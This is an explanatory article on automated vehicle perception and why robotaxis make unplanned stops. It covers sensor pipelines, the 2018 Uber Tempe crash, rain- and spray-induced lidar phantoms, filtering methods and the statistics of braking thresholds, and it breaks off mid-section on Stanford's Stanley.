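# Why early automated vehicles stopped for the unexpected, and how automated vehicles handle surprises

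## How an automated vehicle sees, decides and stops

An automated vehicle has a computer that steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road, with or without a person ready to take over. A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Robots that found their own way around obstacles existed by the late 1970s, Google was developing a self-driving car by 2009, and several companies now run robotaxi services in American cities. Since automated vehicles began driving on public roads, people have complained that they stop when a human driver would carry on.

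There is an official record of needless braking around other road users, which partly supports the popular picture of cars that brake for every raindrop or for a pedestrian merely standing near the kerb. In March 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled driving software that ran on as many as 258 vehicles. According to the notice from NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, a vehicle could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. The raindrop claim is less well supported. Drops can send laser light back to a sensor, but that doesn't prove that any particular car stopped for one.

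The raindrop and the pedestrian can both be surprises in a narrow sense, as inputs that the system's sensors, categories or predictions do not fit. Engineers often call such inputs corner cases. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts them by whether they arise in the sensor itself (a dead pixel), in the content of the scene (an odd object, or a whole setting unlike the training data), or over time, as a scenario unfolds. Examples in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) include dirt on the lens, an animal, and people who appear only on a billboard. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) instead distinguishes a new object in an otherwise familiar picture from a change that affects the entire sensor input while the objects in it stay familiar. A plastic bag would be an example of the first, and a downpour of the second. What counts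 as a surprise therefore depends on the system and the data behind it, so rain that is ordinary to a human driver can still surprise software whose developers gathered their data in sunny weather.

### From sensor to brake

According to an undated page from Technion, the Israeli technical university, a human driver understands that there is no reason to swerve for a plastic bag drifting across the lane, but computers could not yet make that distinction.

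Most automated vehicles process such an event in similar stages. Zoox (2026) lists localization (working out where the vehicle is), perception, prediction, planning and control. An accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is unusually informative about how these stages work. The NTSB analyzed the software of an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. That software would have processed a bag through the same steps.

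An automated vehicle first collects data from its sensors. Uber's car, a modified Volvo SUV, had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar. Cameras record colour and shape, and the car relied on them to read traffic lights. Radar measures distance by timing reflected radio waves and can also estimate speed. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points that mark where something reflected the light. Radar probably barely detects the bag, since thin plastic lets radio waves through. The bag appears in the lidar data as a small cluster of points above the road, and in the camera image as a pale patch whose outline keeps changing. Surprises can arise even before any software interprets the data, such as when dirt covers a lens, low sun blinds a camera, or rain adds stray points to the point cloud.

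Perception is the software that turns these readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Waymo (2020) published a picture of its system at an intersection in Mountain View, California, which shows the objects as coloured boxes, with green and purple for vehicles, yellow for pedestrians and red for cyclists. The software first has to determine whether the lidar points are real or false positives, as Axios' *A puddle can throw off sophisticated AV sensors* (2019) explained. It then labels each object. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and labelled everything else "other", which presumably would have included a bag. AEye's *Edge Case False Positive* (2022) argues that a camera can hardly tell soft objects from hard ones, because soft objects come in an almost infinite variety of shapes. The claim is plausible, though AEye sells lidar and has an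 interest in making it.

Perception software can also mistake something for a familiar object. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes image software that mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists on the road. A second type of sensor, such as lidar, helps because it would detect a flat panel where the camera software reported a rider.

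Tracking links each object to its appearance in the previous frame and works out its heading and speed from the change in position. This is hard with a bag, which tumbles, flattens and fills again, so the software may label it differently from one frame to the next. These label changes were a problem in Uber's design because each one made the software ignore everything it had recorded about the object's earlier movement.

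The prediction stage uses an object's label and track to generate the paths it might follow. Uber's software gave most objects a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated its current position as fixed, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. Under those rules, a bag drifting in from the side would not have counted as an obstacle until it was in front of the car. For a bag, the worst result would be late, sharp braking. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the software labelled her by turns as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but, according to the NTSB, the software placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

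The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Uber's planner started from a mapped route and adjusted it whenever another object's predicted path crossed the car's. If there is a bag in the lane, the planner can continue, steer around it or brake. The right choice depends on whether the object is soft, which none of the earlier stages has measured. Control software then converts the plan into steering and brake commands. If the car stops for the bag, the brakes have worked as intended and the fault lies several stages earlier.

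### Phantom obstacles, missed obstacles and unplanned stops

A phantom obstacle, or false positive, is an object that perception reports although nothing solid is there. A missed obstacle, or false negative, is a real object that perception fails to report or the planner disregards. The Tempe pedestrian was a missed obstacle because the planner did not act until it was too late, even though the sensors had registered her for more than five seconds. More recently, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its robotaxis (The Next Web, 2026). The bag is harder to classify, because perception correctly reports an object but the vehicle wrongly treats it as something that could do damage.

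Developers can reduce missed detections by accepting more false positives, which are reports of objects that aren't there. Perception software reports an object when the evidence for it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more real obstacles but also produces more false positives. Buhler, Gaidon and colleagues observe that safe systems typically minimize missed detections and accept a higher rate of false positives. They add that this caution is also potentially dangerous, since the vehicle may take evasive action to avoid something imaginary.

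An unplanned stop is a halt that neither the route nor the traffic rules called for, whether or not it was justified. San Francisco's transportation authority was already using the phrase in January 2023, in a statement to Fortune (2023) about blocked lanes and the robotaxi company Cruise. The term needs to cover both justified and unjustified stops because an onlooker often cannot tell them apart. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* gives an example from Chris Urmson, who led the technical side of Google's car project. His test car stopped before a crosswalk for no apparent reason, and he had begun to tell his co-driver that it was probably a software bug when an elderly woman stepped out from behind a row of parked cars. Urmson took this as a sign that the system could detect more than a person can. But this is one anecdote from the project's own technical lead, and a bug that happened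 to stop the car at that moment would have looked the same to the people inside.

Developers can also avoid some surprises by limiting where and when the vehicle drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather conditions, speeds and hours for which they designed the system. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. A regulator now approves the domain for robotaxis. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo cites an expanded domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip, because it has left its domain or something has failed, is meant to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition.

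### A separate layer for emergency braking

Some vehicles carry a second, simpler system that watches for an imminent collision and can overrule the main one. Zoox describes an extra layer that checks the main software's planned path for collisions, using its own perception and algorithms, and decides whether to intervene. In a job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, Zoox says that the layer processes raw sensor data with a mix of geometric methods and deep learning, and that it looks only for near-collisions along the intended path. If the main software misreads an object, a系统 that never uses its labels has a fair chance of not repeating the error. However, the second system also produces false alarms of its own, which can cause unplanned stops.

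Uber's test car shows what can go wrong when two such systems are incompatible. The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its own system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably generous, because the simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without replacing all of its functions. Uber later made Volvo's emergency braking available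 during automated driving.

### From the Stanford Cart to the robotaxi

The Stanford Cart was a camera on wheels that a mainframe computer steered by radio. In 1979 it crossed a room full of obstacles in about five hours. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes the program that controlled it. At each stop, the camera slid along a 50 cm track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive features, calculated their distance from how they shifted between pictures, and planned a path around them. The Cart then rolled forward about a metre. Brooks, who was Moravec's assistant for a summer, recalls in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (2023) that it drove this distance without using its camera. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes.

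The Cart already made both kinds of error. It never missed a chair, but it missed obstacles made of clean white cardboard about half the time because they had too little texture to provide features to track. Outdoors, the program ran so slowly that shadows moved up to half a metre between halts, and it often tracked their sharp edges. Errors in its position estimate also made it record the same obstacle twice, until a clear path looked blocked. Moravec later worked out that looser filtering would have prevented the worst misses but added a few "ghost obstacles", one or two of which might have caused a needless swerve. Developers still have to balance the risk of missing real obstacles against the risk of reacting to false ones.

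Automated vehicles became faster with the desert races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2004 and 2005. The best robot of 2004, built by Urmson's Carnegie Mellon team, covered 7 of 150 miles before getting stuck in an embankment, according to a Rockefeller Foundation profile of him. A Stanford team won the following year. In 2007 Urmson's team won a third contest, over 60 miles of city-like streets, and in 2009 he joined Google.

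Google's early test cars drove routes that people had already driven and mapped. Urmson told Scientific American that a lane shifted by half its width would probably confuse the car, and that the project had not yet addressed how to handle unexpected events. For that reason, two people rode in every car.

By August 2014 the cars had driven more than 700,000 miles, and Urmson, now director of the project, volunteered a list of their remaining limitations to MIT Technology Review (*Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars*, 2014). Google had never driven them in snow and, for safety reasons, did not test them in heavy rain. The software detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, so it could not have picked out a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. The sensors could not tell a rock from crumpled paper, and the car would try to drive around either.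 It could not detect a pothole, or an open manhole without cones around it. At an unmapped four-way stop, it might drive very slowly and cautiously.

The list describes Google's cars in 2014, and it only partly matches the popular picture of early automated vehicles stopping for the unexpected. Google kept the cars out of heavy rain, and they steered around crumpled paper. The list includes missed hazards, such as the pothole, as well as excessive caution.

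Low-speed shuttles, which are small driverless buses on short fixed routes, date from the same decade. A slow vehicle needs little room to brake, and its needless stops do less harm. Google took the same precaution with its small prototypes, capping them at 25 mph. In November 2015 Fortune (2015) reported that a police officer had pulled one over for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone.

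Robotaxis have no one behind the wheel. California approved them as a commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023, and Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had hundreds there by the end of 2025. Tesla started a service in Austin in June 2025, and Zoox opened to the public in San Francisco that November, according to The Robot Report. Vehicles now have more sensors than Google's first cars did. Zoox's combine cameras, radar, lidar and heat-sensing infrared cameras to give a view of more than 100 metres in every direction, according to another article in The Robot Report.

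City officials had complained of "abrupt and inexplicable stops" before the 2023 approval, and the complaint arose again when Waymo's cars blocked roads during a power cut in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Cruise told Fortune in 2023 that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods because the company had designed them to err on the side of caution when the safest path was unclear.

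## Rain, snow and spray as false obstacles

In its account of cars that paused when the safest path was unclear, Cruise did not specify what made the path unclear. Rain is an obvious possibility. Researchers have seen tracking software mistake blown snow for dozens of objects on an open road. However, it is harder to find a documented stop that was confirmed to be caused by rain. A test vehicle in Seoul stopped suddenly in clear weather because it mistook a row of bushes for another vehicle.

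### What a droplet does to a laser pulse

If a lidar pulse's echo arrives after a time *t*, the distance is *R* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. The sensor also measures the echo's strength, but neither measurement directly identifies what sent the light back.

A raindrop in the beam scatters light in all directions. A little of it goes straight back to the sensor and arrives early, ahead of any echo from the car or pedestrian further on. Most of the rest leaves the beam for good, so less light reaches the real object, and the echo from that object loses light again on its way home. Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), in *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*, set out the equation that covers both effects. For evenly spread rain it simplifies to:

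$$P(R) = K\,\frac{\beta\,e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^{2}}$$

*P* is the power the sensor receives from distance *R*, and *K* is a constant that depends on the sensor and its pulse energy. The backscatter term, *β*, measures how strongly whatever is at that distance sends light back. The attenuation term contains *α*, the share of light that the rain removes per metre, and a factor of 2 because the light crosses the rain twice. The *R*² accounts for the returning light spreading out.

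This short form is inaccurate close to the vehicle. Automotive lidar pulses in 2011 typically lasted 10 to 20 nanoseconds, which made each pulse 3 to 6 metres long, so echoes from drops at slightly different distances overlapped. Rasshofer and colleagues therefore add up the echoes along the whole pulse, and they describe the zone 5 to 15 metres ahead as especially important for rain and fog.

*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) applies the physics to each beam separately. Its program places drops at random along the beam and picks the one with the strongest echo. If both that echo and the echo from the real object are too weak to detect, the program deletes the point. If the drop's echo is detectable and stronger than the object's, the program moves the point to the drop, so every false point near the sensor leaves a hole in the object behind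 it. Otherwise the point stays on the object, with slightly more error in its distance.

The rule also explains why false points are concentrated near the sensor. A lidar beam widens as it travels, so a more distant drop covers a smaller share of it, and the drop's echo weakens with roughly the fourth power of distance. A car is wider than the beam, so its echo weakens only with the square of distance.

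The paper's simulated sensor had a range of 120 metres and a beam that widened by 3 millimetres per metre travelled. Water reflects about 2% of the light that hits it head-on. With these figures, the paper's formulas imply that a 2-millimetre drop two metres away returns about five times as much light as a dark car (10% reflective) at 30 metres, so the sensor would report the drop and miss the car with that beam. The sensor would stop detecting the drop at about three and a half metres, and at ten metres the drop would return only 1/625 of the light it returned at two. Real beams start out wider than this idealised one, which makes nearby drops somewhat harder to detect.

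Far objects fade for the other reason, attenuation. Kilic and colleagues checked their calculations against an older formula in which the loss in decibels per kilometre is 1.45 × *r*^0.64, where *r* is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. By this formula, heavy rain of 25 mm/h weakens the light by about 11 decibels per kilometre, so an echo from 100 metres away loses about 40% of its light. The simulated sensor could then detect a bright surface at up to about 94 metres instead of 120. Its range for the dark car falls only from 40 metres to 36.

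Fog can be much worse. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in a Japanese weather chamber. With visibility down to 17 metres, lidar detected a human figure from only 13 metres away, and with too few points to recognise it easily. In thinner fog, it detected the figure from 47 metres away.

Kilic and colleagues tested how well three detection programs found vehicles in point clouds from recordings published by Waymo. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. The programs scored between 58 and 64 for vehicles in clear weather and between 40 and 49 in real rain, though the rainy recordings showed different scenes, so rain may not account for the whole drop. In simulated rain, the programs reported false objects around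 scattered points and also missed real ones, which Kilic and colleagues attributed mainly to lost points. Rain can therefore cause a vehicle to keep going when it should stop, or to stop when it should keep going. At a 2014 competition in South Korea, two automated vehicles that had completed the course on the first day crashed on the second, after rain that morning.

### Wet lenses, cameras and radar

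A raindrop in the air can put a false point on the road ahead, but a film of water on the lidar's window mainly dims everything beyond it. Zhang and colleagues summarise research in which ordinary falling rain was very unlikely to reduce a small lidar's signal by more than 10%, while drops on the window reduced it by between 25% and 50%. Dirt can be worse than water; an even layer of dust cut one scanner's maximum range by 75%.

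Cameras don't send out light, so they don't produce false readings from early echoes. But a single drop on the lens can blur or distort enough of the image to make it useless. Snow that lands on the lens may melt into slush and refreeze as an opaque layer. Wet roads also reflect headlights and low sun, making it hard to set one exposure for the whole scene.

Radar is the sensor least affected by rain. The usual explanation, that rain absorbs less of its signal, may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues put the loss in heavy rain at about 10 decibels per kilometre for a typical 77 GHz car radar and about 35 for lidar. But their lidar figure is for visibility below 500 metres, and the rain formula above gives only about 11 for lidar. Wavelength probably matters too. In the University of York guidance *Handling change during operation*, Gadd notes that radar's long waves can pass through some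 materials. At 77 GHz they are about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than lidar's. A radar beam is also much wider, so one drop fills very little of it.

Radar gives a coarse picture and often fails to detect pedestrians. Simulations cited by Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy rain makes this worse, because scatter from the drops competes with the weak echo from a person.

### How false points become a phantom car

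A single false point, such as one caused by a raindrop, is unlikely to make most designs brake. Perception software normally groups nearby points into clusters before it looks for objects, and it tends to discard a point with no neighbours as noise. Problems arise when many false points lie close together and stay together from one sweep to the next.

The most detailed account of how this happens is a Cornell University paper, *All Weather Perception* (Radecki, Campbell and Matzen, 2016). It used Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Cornell had built for the 2007 DARPA race, with cameras, radar and several lidars. The car's software first removed lidar points within 30 centimetres of the ground. It then looked for "car-sized" clusters, which had to be under 15 metres long and contain at least seven points, one of them more than a metre high. A separate filter looked for "person-sized" clusters,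 which were dense clumps of points surrounded by empty space. A tracker combined these clusters with the camera and radar data to estimate what each object was and where it was heading.

These rules would reject a lone drop, but a plume of spray behind a car can satisfy them because it is dense, surrounded by empty road, and moving at the speed of traffic. When Skynet followed other vehicles through snow and water, the software misidentified the spray as people or cars, depending on the plume's size. In one recorded scene, dozens of phantom objects filled several car lengths of road. The software had no track where the real car was, although the car was plainly visible on camera and the spray did not affect radar.

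Exhaust was the bigger surprise. In cold or damp air, exhaust fumes and steam from street vents condensed into clouds that people could barely see but that reflected a lot of laser light. In one example, the software first treated a plume as part of the car that produced it. Two seconds later, the car drove off through a green light, the plume drifted behind it, and the software reported both a person and a car where the plume was.

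Snow could also affect the vehicle's collision avoidance more directly. Skynet kept an occupancy grid, a map of the area around the vehicle that marks which squares contain something solid. Snowflakes are white, large and slow enough to reflect several beams, so the grid marked squares close to the vehicle as occupied. Radecki and colleagues considered these false readings a safety concern because they were so near the vehicle.

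Wet roads sometimes caused the opposite error, making real objects seem further away than they were, or below ground. This happened when laser light bounced off the road surface on its way to or from an object, which lengthened its path. A vehicle that relies on such a reading may brake too late.

On a closed course, Skynet met a second vehicle or two pedestrians at an intersection in three set scenarios. The team ran each scenario five times in each of four conditions: sunshine, night, wet roads under cloud, and snow and rain. They also drove Skynet around Ithaca, New York, at up to 35 mph, for more than 30 miles and two hours in each condition. The phantom obstacles behind other vehicles appeared during these city drives.

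| Closed-course result | Sunny | Snow and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Real object tracked, all sensors | 99.8% of the time | 99.5% |
| Tracked object correctly labelled, all sensors | 87.5% | 74.4% |
| Person labelled as car or the reverse, all sensors | 0% | 4.0% |
| Tracked object correctly labelled, lidar and radar only | 66.4% | 60.1% |

The figures measure only how well the software followed real objects, so a phantom elsewhere on the road would not have lowered them. The evidence for phantoms comes from observed scenes and includes no rate per mile and no data on braking. The clustering was also deliberately crude. Even in clear weather, only 55% of the person-sized clusters were people, and many of the others were signs, fence posts and telephone poles. Software that learns from labelled examples might handle spray better, though it can make its own mistakes.

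Lee, Jung and Kim (2024), of Seoul National University, tested software of that newer type in *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding*. They recorded data with a Hyundai bus carrying six lidars around the Gyeongbokgung palace in Seoul, and with a Kia van carrying four lidars in fog and rain near Gangneung on the east coast. They processed the data with PointPillars, a widely used program that divides the point cloud into vertical columns and gives every object it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system ignores any object that scores below a chosen threshold.

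The sudden stop happened on a clear day. Bushes along the right side of the road returned many points in roughly the shape of vehicles. The software mistook them for vehicles changing lanes into the test vehicle's path, so the test vehicle stopped. The software also detected nonexistent vehicles in the empty lanes ahead and to the right in heavy rain, and in the air in thick fog. Lee and colleagues describe the rain and fog cases as false detections in recorded data, and attribute a stop only to the bushes. They don't say how often the stops occurred or how fast the vehicle was going.

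The fog result also shows a gap in the simulations. Kilic and colleagues model fog as weakening echoes but never creating false points, because each droplet is too small to matter on its own. On the road near Gangneung, the droplets together returned enough light to register as a vehicle.

To filter out phantom vehicles, Lee and colleagues required a higher score for nearby objects than for distant ones. A nearby car returns many points and usually scores well, so a middling score is more suspicious for a nearby object than for a distant one. The minimum score falls from about 0.68 right beside the vehicle to 0.62 at ten metres, and levels off beyond a set distance. In the example scenes, this removed the phantom vehicles and kept the real ones.

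The numbers are less convincing than the pictures. Lee and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, and compared it with a fixed minimum score of 0.5. With the method, the share of real cars that PointPillars found fell from 80.7% to 78.6%, and the share of its reports that were correct fell from 84.7% to 81.3%. They count this as an improvement because the two figures moved closer together, but a vehicle with those results would miss more cars and report more cars that weren't there. Another program, PV-RCNN, raised its share of correct reports from 73.1% to 79.2%, but found 89.3% of the cars instead of 96.9%. The method may still help on streets with more clutter than KITTI, but Lee and colleagues give no counts from their own drives that would show whether it does.

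### Removing the false points

Most remedies are meant to remove weather from the point cloud before the software detects objects. The simplest is to draw a small sphere around every point and delete the point if too few others fall inside. This works on scattered drops, but it also deletes real objects in the distance, because the beams spread out and leave wide gaps between points. With beams a fifth of a degree apart, neighbouring points on a flat surface are 3.5 centimetres apart at ten metres and 35 centimetres apart at a hundred.

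*Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual correction, which is to let the search radius grow with distance. Another version compares each point's spacing with the average for the whole cloud. The survey describes both as so slow that they were hardly usable in a moving vehicle, though later versions run faster. Even with a larger radius, the filter may remove a distant pole that returns only one or two points, because they have too few neighbours, and it can keep a dense plume of spray, whose points have many.

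Rain can also produce clumps of false points. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) reports on more than 10,000 miles of lidar recordings from trucks on public roads. In light rain, the false points were mostly scattered near the sensor. In one stretch of heavy rain, they formed a sizeable cluster that perception software could have treated as an object to avoid. A filter that keeps points with close neighbours would not have removed this cluster.

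Those clustered points were distinguishable by their echoes, which were almost always very weak. Some filters therefore delete faint, nearby points. Dreissig and colleagues cite an analysis that found weather noise to be dense, faint and close to the sensor, and a filter that uses these properties did well on snowy scans. But Radecki and colleagues could not tell snowflakes from real objects by the strength of their echoes. The two results come from different sensors, so a threshold that works on one lidar may fail on another. Filtering out faint points is also risky in principle, because wet objects return less light than dry ones, and a filter strict enough to remove all the rain might also remove a person in a dark, soaked coat.

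A lidar can also record more than one echo per pulse. If a drop covers only part of the beam, the rest of the light travels on to the real object and produces a second echo. Skynet's lidars, made by Ibeo, had a built-in filter that used these echoes. When a pulse came back twice and the first echo was weaker or shorter, the filter treated the first as a raindrop and kept the second. This removed only a small portion of the rain and had little effect on snow. Some newer lidars let the user choose the last echo instead of the strongest, which Zhang and colleagues say gives a more accurate picture as fog thickens. But a thin real object in front of a solid one, such as a branch in front of a wall, could disappear along with the rain. Recording the entire returning signal keeps all the information but needs far more computing power.

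Software can instead learn to label each point as rain, snow or solid. According to Dreissig and colleagues, neural networks trained for this remove noise better than the hand-written filters and run faster on graphics processors. Some networks compare successive sweeps, since raindrops change much faster between sweeps than the street does. The labels needed for training are hard to obtain. People often can't tell which points in a rainy point cloud are rain, and in 2023 only one of the public road datasets in the survey had weather labels for individual points, and those were for snow.

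Researchers therefore make the rain themselves. *TripleMixer* (2024) adds simulated rain to clear recordings and labels as rain every point that the simulation has moved. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) combines noise removal with object detection for vehicles that share their lidar data. It uses simulated rain, snow and fog because no real recordings of such vehicles in bad weather existed. Its raindrops are perfect spheres up to 6 millimetres across, spread evenly through the air. Removing them shows that a program can undo the simulation, which is much easier than removing real spray behind a lorry on a motorway. Weather chambers also differ from real roads. Their test objects usually stand still, so no wheels throw up spray, and lidars in the Japanese chamber detected the sprinkler water as vertical columns.

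Developers can add simulated weather to the training examples so that the detection software learns to handle it, which may work better than cleaning the data. Dreissig and colleagues report that this made detection more robust than removing the noise did, though the comparison they cite comes from a single study of snow. Kilic and colleagues obtained modest gains with this method. After training with their simulated rain, the three programs scored between 2 and 6 points higher in real rain. One of them improved even more with an older simulation that Kilic and colleagues considered less realistic, so the most realistic simulation isn't always the most useful.

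Radar provides an independent check on lidar. If lidar detects a car where radar detects nothing, the car may well be spray. Combining the sensors, which engineers call fusion, would have helped in the Cornell scenes, where the exhaust plume did not affect radar. But a vehicle that ignored every lidar object without a radar match would also ignore many pedestrians, because radar often misses them. Ignoring an unmatched object is therefore safer when it looks like a car than when it looks like a person, and the plume in Ithaca looked like both.

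Wipers, washers and air jets keep the sensor windows clear but don't remove water from the air. Some sensors partly clean themselves, such as Skynet's spinning Velodyne lidar, which threw off most of the water that landed on it. Packed snow and ice are harder to remove and could disable even the radar after motorway driving.

The truck study, *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud*, takes a more modest approach and measures how far the sensor can be trusted, without removing any points. It divides each sweep into small windows and checks whether neighbouring points lie at similar distances, as they do on a solid surface, or at random ones, as they do in rain. It also takes account of unusually faint echoes. The resulting score could alert the vehicle when conditions exceed its design limits. The score also picks up problems other than weather. The trucks' lidars produced clouds of false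 points because of a broken component and, on one badly shielded unit, interference from a mobile phone mast. The paper warns that a faulty lidar could make a vehicle brake hard on a sunny day.

### When the weather itself is the reason to stop

Waymo's 2016 post *Sensing in the rain. The limits of self-driving in sunny California* confirmed that the company's lasers detected rain and that it had to teach its cars to see through raindrops and clouds of exhaust. Waymo had fitted a small wiper to the sensor dome and used radar to see through the clutter. The cars estimated how heavy the rain was and drove more cautiously in the wet. Some stops were deliberate, since in a bad storm the cars pulled over by themselves and waited for conditions to improve.

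That was a change from 2014, when Google kept its cars out of heavy rain. It also means a car stopped at the roadside in a downpour may have been following its instructions. Waymo's post confirms that drops appeared in the lidar data, but it doesn't report that they ever made a car brake.

Shuttle operators often set their own weather limits. The University of Michigan took its driverless campus shuttle, Mcity, out of service whenever rain or snow was heavy enough for the windscreen wipers to run continuously. In Estonia, the Sohjoa Baltic project's minibus failed to charge properly overnight in the cold, and heating used so much power that the operators had to shorten its working day, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Finnish company Sensible4, by contrast, kept its bus running in snow during open test drives.

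Between January and August 2019, Denver's public transport agency tested a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (2019) reports that the sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain and disrupted the service, citing a blog post by the agency's head but giving no figures. This is the closest of the shuttle cases to the popular picture, but "malfunctioned" could mean phantom obstacles, blocked sensor windows or a loss of range, and there is no way to tell which without a log of stops by cause.

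In 2021 Zhang and colleagues wrote that automated vehicles barely operated in heavy rain or snow, and the commercial service they named, Waymo's, was in Phoenix, a desert city. Waymo now also has hundreds of cars in San Francisco, where winters are wet, so those cars presumably drive in ordinary rain. Heavy storms and snow are still harder, because even a vehicle that sees the road perfectly has to deal with ice and flooded streets.

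## When a doubtful detection should trigger the brakes

No filter removes every false point without also removing some real objects. An automated vehicle therefore often has to decide whether to brake before its sensors can confirm that an object is there. Braking needlessly and failing to brake in time have both hurt people. Passengers have fallen in shuttles that stopped abruptly, and the pedestrian in Tempe died after Uber's software delayed braking.

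### Weighing a needless stop against a collision

Suppose the software estimates that an obstacle is real with probability *p*. If the vehicle brakes for nothing, the harm is *C*_false, which covers delay, discomfort and the risk of a rear-end collision. If it drives on and the obstacle is real, the harm from the collision is *C*_missed. For simplicity, we treat braking for a real obstacle and driving on along a clear road as harmless.

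The expected cost of braking is then (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and the expected cost of driving on is *p* × *C*_missed. Braking is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{missed}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If missing an obstacle is 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 0.001. It should therefore brake even when it is 99.8% sure that the road is clear. Among detections that only just pass the threshold, about 999 stops in every 1,000 would be needless, so passengers may find the braking absurdly cautious even when the vehicle follows the rule perfectly.

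The values of 1 and 999 are only an illustration, and the right ones depend on the situation. If a lorry is following closely, a needless stop might count as 50 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 50/1,049, or nearly 5%. To use the rule properly, a vehicle therefore has to watch the road behind it as well as the road ahead. The harm from a miss also depends on what the object might be. Hitting a plastic bag does almost no harm, but a vehicle that can't tell a bag from a rock has to brake for both.

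The probability *p* is also hard to know. A confidence score of 0.6 from a detection program doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of such objects are real, so the minimum score of 0.62 that researchers in Seoul required for nearby vehicles can't be compared directly with a probability threshold of 0.001. To turn a score into a probability, developers have to check how often detections with that score turned out to be real, and the rate may differ between a dry street and a wet motorway.

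### Waiting for another frame

A vehicle can often improve its estimate by waiting for more data. Suppose a sensor delivers 10 frames a second and the software reports a phantom obstacle in 1% of them. That is 36,000 frames an hour, so a vehicle that braked at every report would brake needlessly 360 times an hour.

Now suppose the vehicle brakes only after three reports in a row. If the errors are independent, meaning that a phantom in one frame makes a phantom in the next no more likely, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. False triggers then fall to about one every 28 hours. Waiting for the third frame delays braking by only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) covers 3 metres.

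Requiring three detections in a row before braking works less well if the software detects real obstacles unreliably. With a detection rate of 90% per frame, the vehicle needs 3.7 frames on average to get three in a row. At 50%, it needs 14 frames on average, so it brakes about 1.3 seconds after the first frame, having covered nearly 20 metres. The delay is longest for the objects that are hardest to detect, such as a person in dark clothing.

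Requiring a detection to last three frames is less effective against spray, because its errors aren't independent. A plume behind a lorry is still in almost the same place a tenth of a second later, so a false report in one frame makes another very likely in the next. Suppose phantoms still appear in 1% of frames, but each has a 90% chance of lasting into the next frame. There would be 36 phantoms an hour, lasting about a second each, and 29 of them would survive for three frames. That is about 800 times as many false triggers as there would be if the errors were independent. A longer wait would remove more of them, but it would also delay braking for every real obstacle.

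Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested a three-frame rule in a driving simulator. To imitate attacks that fool lidar with objects placed by the road, they added false obstacles to the perception software's output and deleted real ones. The rule cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, which is useful but far less than the 99.99% calculated for independent errors. The 63.7% figure depends on how long the team made the false obstacles last, so it doesn't predict how well the rule would work on a real road.

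### How Stanley learned to ignore phantom obstacles

Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 desert race, sometimes detected obstacles that weren't there. Five laser scanners on its roof pointed down at the ground ahead, and its software divided the terrain into a grid. The software marked a square as occupied if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres.

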